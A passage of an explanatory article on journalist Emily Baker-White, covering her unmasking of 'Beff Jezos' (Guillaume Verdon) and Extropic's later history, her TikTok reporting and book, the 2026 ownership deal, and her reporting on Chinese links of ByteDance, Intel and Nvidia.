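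Solana argued that public dissent had become so risky that people needed anonymity to express important but unpopular views. Verdon said that he had wanted his ideas "evaluated for themselves," and that posting anonymously had let him think more freely. Both are good reasons to protect most pseudonymous writers, including those who could lose a job over an unpopular opinion. But Verdon's wish is a weaker reason when he is arguing about an industry in which he has a business, because readers have reason to discount such arguments. If Forbes had reported that the account's owner ran an AI hardware startup but left out his name, readers could not have checked the claim, and others might still have been able to identify him from the description.

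On balance, the public-interest case for naming Verdon is sound, but it depends more on his business than on his follower count. Forbes appears not to have named his co-founder, Bayeslord, who was still anonymous when Verdon spoke to Fridman. This is weak evidence against Solana's theory that the article was a warning to every anonymous poster, although the reporters may not have known who Bayeslord was.

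Verdon could no longer speak without consequences for his company or choose when to reveal his identity. He feared that powerful people now knew "where to apply pressure to silence me." His investors evidently stayed with him. On December 4, three days after the story, Extropic announced $14.1 million in early funding, led by Kindred Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023). The investors had probably committed the money before the story, so the announcement doesn't show that the publicity helped him. The story may also have discouraged other people from posting anonymously, though that effect would be hard to measure.

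### Verdon and Extropic up to 2026

The day after the story, Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name. Within a week he was discussing the identification with Bayeslord and others in an Upstream podcast episode, *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). By the end of December, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) described him as speaking openly as himself. Roose thought the unmasking had reduced e/acc's mystique but not its followers' enthusiasm.

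In March 2024, Extropic presented a prototype superconducting processor and a short technical paper. The company said its designs would eventually be many orders of magnitude faster and more energy efficient than digital processors, as Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* reported. Conventional chips suppress random electrical noise, but Extropic wants to use it to generate the random samples that many AI programs need.

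404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the movement's political hopes fared worse. But on July 29, 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the Trump administration's Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to develop its chips and make them at an American factory. The letter is a plan to provide money, not yet an award. Verdon told Fridman in 2023 that he wanted "separation of AI and state," but he was talking mainly about the government favoring the biggest AI companies. A grant to a small hardware company would not plainly contradict that, though it would give the state a part in choosing which technologies succeed.

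In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduced AI models designed for the company's new silicon chip, the Z1. The models resemble transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. Extropic reported that they were more than 100 times as energy efficient as models running on graphics processors, the chips most AI companies use.

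## The TikTok book, the forced sale and reporting on AI companies, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Congress passed, and President Joe Biden signed, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, the divestiture law that Baker-White's reporting had helped to bring about. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, explains its terms. The law forbids companies to provide the services that keep a ByteDance app running in the US, such as distributing or updating it. The ban lifts if the president determines that no foreign adversary controls the app and that its US business has no operational relationship with the former owner, including "any cooperation" on running the recommendation algorithm. A foreign stake of 20 percent or more counts as control.

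ByteDance had until January 19, 2025, the day before Donald Trump's second inauguration, to sell TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, and TikTok briefly went dark shortly before the deadline, according to Law360. In KQED's *Emily Baker-White on ‘The War Over TikTok’*, a fall 2025 radio interview, Baker-White said that Trump, still a private citizen, had asked Apple, Google and Oracle to disobey the law, and that they brought the app back within hours. Her account oversimplifies what Apple and Google did, since Law360 reported that both were still keeping TikTok out of their app stores after Trump took office.

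Trump's first executive order delayed enforcement of the law for 75 days. He granted five extensions in all, and each one left TikTok dependent on his goodwill, because he could have started enforcing the law at any time. Baker-White wrote about this in a Forbes article headlined "To Solve The TikTok Problem, Trump Has To Give Up His Control." According to the summary in Prowly's media-database page *Emily Baker-white*, a successful deal would end both China's and Trump's leverage over the app in the US.

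### *Every Screen on the Planet*

Norton published Baker-White's book, *Every Screen on the Planet: The War Over TikTok*, in September 2025. She had already received the 2024 Impact Award for her TikTok stories at BuzzFeed News and Forbes, Roush reported.

The book begins with ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming's idea of "information looking for people," where older platforms had served "people looking for information." A Facebook user picks friends and a YouTube user types a search, but TikTok starts playing a video when the user opens the app. The algorithm then learns from what the person does, including how long they linger before swiping and what makes them quit in anger. Baker-White describes this as relying on revealed preferences more than stated ones. She told KQED that someone may pause on videos about divorce or alcoholism without wanting more of them, but the app will infer an interest.

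In an excerpt that Forbes published, she also described how a group of ordinary curators in their twenties, including one named Jorge, had shaped TikTok's algorithm. Even in its early days, the feed was partly a product of employees' choices.

TikTok's feed is hard to check because everyone sees a different selection, and viewers who never requested a particular video won't notice that it is missing. In *TikTok was scared and freaked out*, Baker-White said that outsiders could not monitor trending videos, let alone watch the whole platform for influence campaigns, and that she hoped TikTok would give researchers useful data. These limits would make subtle interference from Beijing hard to spot. In Marketplace's *“Every Screen on the Planet” dissects the fraught geopolitical conflict over TikTok*, she said officials feared that such interference could "turn us against each other."

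The book's second main argument is that TikTok could not credibly promise to keep ByteDance out, because "TikTok effectively was ByteDance." Some TikTok employees had ByteDance email addresses, and some told Baker-White that their paychecks and tax documents came from ByteDance. Others did not know which company formally employed their colleagues. She didn't think this was necessarily sinister, since TikTok had started as another ByteDance app. But the overlap made separating the companies much harder than moving data to an American server, and it undercut years of public statements that they were distinct.

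Her third argument concerns governments in general. The Commonwealth Club's event announcement, *The Superpower Struggle to Control TikTok, with Emily Baker-White and Mike Isaac*, describes the book as covering how the US government sought its own backdoor access to observe and influence TikTok's data stream. According to the announcement, Baker-White believes the fight will either give autocrats a blueprint for warping what people see or close the open internet. A ban would therefore do harm even if it removed Beijing's influence.

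Trump's change of mind is her main American example. He was angry at the app in 2020, after K-pop fans used it to troll his campaign. In 2024 he saw that helping TikTok would hurt Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta. At a crucial moment that year, Trump also met privately with Jeffrey Yass, a Republican donor and major investor in ByteDance. Both men said through representatives that they had not discussed TikTok's fate. The meeting is grounds for suspicion but doesn't establish why Trump changed sides. Baker-White ends the book by writing that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, "have defined this app's future."

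### Objections to the book

Barrett, a law professor and former journalist, called the book "useful but odd" in his Lawfare review. He thought it was thoroughly reported and praised its telling of Trump's reversal, but he was puzzled by how gently Baker-White treats the people she writes about. She reports that ByteDance used fake accounts to attract users, lied about access to American data, and complied with Chinese censorship by removing videos of Tiananmen Square and of abuses against Uyghurs. Yet she repeatedly describes Yiming as being in an "impossible" position when Chinese officials made demands.

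Barrett answered that nobody had forced Yiming to build an entertainment app when he could have worked on cancer screening or batteries, or to sell it in the US and then lie about it. The point about lying is a good one, because pressure from Beijing can explain why ByteDance censored videos but is a much weaker excuse for misleading Americans about who could see their data. The comparison with cancer screening would count equally against anyone who makes entertainment.

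Baker-White's sympathy also fits her argument better than Barrett allows. The danger she describes arises because even a well-meaning executive could not refuse the Chinese government. If Yiming could have refused, there would be less reason to worry about ByteDance owning TikTok.

She has been similarly mild about the people who tracked her. She told Marketplace that the tracking was "not really very scary, but very, very dumb of them," and called it a "massive unforced error." She added that they could have done the same to American service members or Chinese dissidents abroad. She appreciated the apology from TikTok's communications employee, and she took the firings and the published findings as signs that the company cared to some extent. But she would not rule out a repeat, because decisions at ByteDance were chaotic.

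Barrett considered Baker-White's discussion of children the book's "biggest misstep." She writes that "the web" has exposed some children to predators, drugs and self-harm, but has helped others survive abuse by letting them find support they lacked at home. She argues that inquiries into the effects of heavy use on children benefit TikTok, because its platform is no worse than its competitors'. Barrett replied that the issue is social media companies, not the web as a whole. These companies employ large teams to maximize the time people spend on their apps, he argued, and could reduce the harm without destroying the supportive communities. He accepted that researchers disagree about the average effect on children's mental health, but said an average can hide serious harm to a minority, which he thought numbered in the millions.

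He pointed to two developments that came after the book. TikTok settled, without admitting liability, with plaintiffs in Los Angeles who accused social media companies of deliberately addicting young people, while Meta and Google went to trial. In early February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary decision that TikTok's endless scroll, automatic playback and recommendation algorithm amounted to an "addictive design" that broke EU law. TikTok called the findings "categorically false." The settlement and preliminary decision don't prove that the design harms children, but they make the question harder to dismiss.

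Barrett has the better argument on this objection, and Baker-White's own words support him. In an interview on Vox's podcast The Gray Area, excerpted in QOSHE's *Why TikTok is so influential*, she agreed that TikTok is designed to take away agency. "We're giving up agency without noticing, because the product is pleasant," she said. If that is true of adults, it is at least as worrying for children. TikTok's rivals use similar designs, but that is a reason to regulate all of them and doesn't show that the designs are harmless.

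### Chinese law, data brokers and Congress

When asked in *TikTok was scared and freaked out* whether her concern about Chinese ownership was that China had different values from a democracy, Baker-White said it was about laws. If American police demand a user's private Facebook data, Zuckerberg can ask for a warrant or go to court, but ByteDance employees in China have no comparable defense. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason when it upheld the divestiture law, citing Chinese laws that require ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with intelligence work.

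Baker-White tells people who don't care whether Beijing sees their dance videos that TikTok also records what they linger on. Someone who is unconcerned today might be a soldier, a congressional aide or an intelligence officer in ten years, and a foreign government could use the old data for blackmail. National security experts described this risk to her, and she presents it as a possibility.

She also said in the 2023 interview that China did not need TikTok to get Americans' data, because it could legally buy the data from American brokers. She suggested that if Congress was serious about protecting users, it should pass stronger privacy laws for everyone. Her argument weakens the surveillance case for a remedy aimed only at TikTok, but it doesn't address control of the feed, since a data broker can't change what users see. Baker-White recognized the difference, saying that TikTok had the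 same problems as Facebook and Twitter with a "geopolitical layer" on top.

Baker-White has not always sided with Congress against TikTok. She objected to how lawmakers treated the company's chief executive at the 2023 hearing, and said that many politicians believed they could "score political points by ranting about China."

### The ownership deal

In September 2025 Trump approved a plan for an American-controlled joint venture to run TikTok in the US. The deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit. Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took 15 percent each, and several other investors took the rest.

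Baker-White had doubted the plan from the start. She told Marketplace that parts of it resembled what ByteDance had offered the Biden administration, which had decided that the separation was not enough. Fortune (2026) made the same comparison after the deal closed. It wrote that the deal largely followed Project Texas, TikTok's earlier plan to keep US data with Oracle, except that ownership had changed.

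Her main question was about the algorithm, which ByteDance was going to license to the joint venture because the Chinese government would not let ByteDance sell it. She explained to KQED that under some licenses the buyer gets a clean copy of the code and can change it freely, while under others the buyer's changes are restricted and the seller pushes updates. The second kind would leave ByteDance with a way to influence the feed. Nobody had released the agreement, so outsiders could not tell which kind it was. Citing Reuters and Bloomberg, she said that ByteDance would also keep control of advertising and e-commerce and receive about half of the US revenue. Advertising worried her because the Chinese government had placed propaganda ads on TikTok in Europe, where they were visible only because of disclosure rules that the US does not have. She still thought the deal was probably better than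 nothing.

Later accounts support part of her concern. According to Legis1, ByteDance still owns the intellectual property behind the algorithm, and the joint venture licenses a copy. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* says some US employees learned that they would work for TT Commerce & Global Services, a separate company that ByteDance owns. Nikolas Behar, a cybersecurity expert at the University of San Diego, told PolitiFact that the code was "still made in China" even though Oracle hosted the service in the US. The Trump administration maintains that the joint venture controls the algorithm, the code and content moderation.

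The Office of Legal Counsel gave the most detailed defense of the deal's independence on July 16, 2026. A 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices if ByteDance, or "an entity owned by" ByteDance, develops or provides it. The lawyers had to decide whether a 19.9 percent stake made ByteDance an owner. They concluded that owning an entity means holding a controlling stake, partly because people call Zuckerberg the owner of Meta even though others hold shares, and partly because the 2024 law sets its limit at 20 percent. They admitted that the two laws could be read the other way, because Congress wrote an exception for divestiture into the 2024 law but not the 2022 one, and so may have wanted a stricter rule for federal devices.

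Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* ridiculed this reading and noted that Americans were still using the app that officials had called a security nightmare. The lawyers' definition of ownership is defensible, but their account of how the app works is less convincing because it relies on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. They reasoned that ByteDance no longer "developed" the app because the joint venture was retraining the algorithm on US data. Retraining changes what an algorithm has learned about viewers, but it can leave the underlying code as ByteDance wrote it. Baker-White had shown in 2022 that a company's assurances about separation could be unreliable. The joint venture has different owners and may deserve more trust, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the license.

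According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok’s US Entity*, people who sued over the deal argued that both Trump's extensions and the sale were illegal, and alleged that the buyers had given millions to his political projects or invested billions in his businesses.

The new ownership also increased the risk of American political pressure on TikTok. Trump wrote in January that TikTok would be "an important Voice" and that it had helped him with young voters. Barrett reported that there was evidence of TikTok blocking posts critical of Trump's immigration policies, but he did not present it. Baker-White reported in Forbes that TikTok had changed its policies in ways that made it easier to share personal data with governments. The company would not tell her whether it was giving data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency.

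### AI and chip companies

Baker-White identified Guillaume Verdon as "Beff Jezos" in 2023, but most of her reporting on AI has grown out of her coverage of China. In 2025 she reported in Forbes that ByteDance was quietly launching new AI apps in the US while Trump held off enforcing the divestiture law. The law covers every app that ByteDance operates, so the delay that kept TikTok running also let the company expand. In another story she listed ByteDance products that faced a ban unless the sale included them, among them the video editor CapCut, the homework helper Gauth and Coze, a tool for building chatbots.

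As the US government was taking a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel that year, she reported that Intel had worked with Uniview, Hikvision and Cloudwalk, three Chinese surveillance companies under US sanctions. This was awkward for the administration, which was presenting itself as tough on China. But the partnerships alone don't show that Intel broke the law, which would depend on what it supplied, when, and under which restrictions.

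She then reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was advertising partnerships with companies partly owned by the Chinese Communist Party. One was ZTE, a telecommunications company that the US has effectively barred from selling its products in the country. A small stake can carry influence, though it doesn't have to mean control. For example, a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1 percent of Douyin Information Service, which holds licenses to some of ByteDance's core technology in China, and that stake comes with a board seat, according to Legis1.

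The Wire China also identified ZTE as an Nvidia partner and reported that Nvidia sorts its partners into more than a dozen categories. In China the most common are resellers and manufacturers that put Nvidia technology into products sold under their own brands. ZTE is one of these manufacturers and sells AI servers that may contain Nvidia chips. "Partner" may therefore describe an ordinary sales arrangement, but such an arrangement could still give companies Washington distrusts access to advanced chips.

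In July 2026 The Wire China (2026) looked beyond Nvidia's advertising to Chinese procurement records. It counted contracts in which the buyer was on the US Entity List, a register of organizations subject to export restrictions, or belonged to a sanctioned defense contractor. It also counted buyers whose names the official data concealed, inferring that such buyers are generally sensitive state bodies. The count left out universities and some companies that do defense work, so it could have missed some military customers.

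Baker-White is not known to have stated a view on the risks of advanced AI or on how governments should regulate it. Her published opinions concern social media, privacy law and Chinese influence, so it is unclear whether she agrees with Verdon or with people who want to slow AI development.

Baker-White was a senior writer and investigative reporter at Forbes in July 2025, and Barrett wrote in February 2026 that she was still writing for the magazine.
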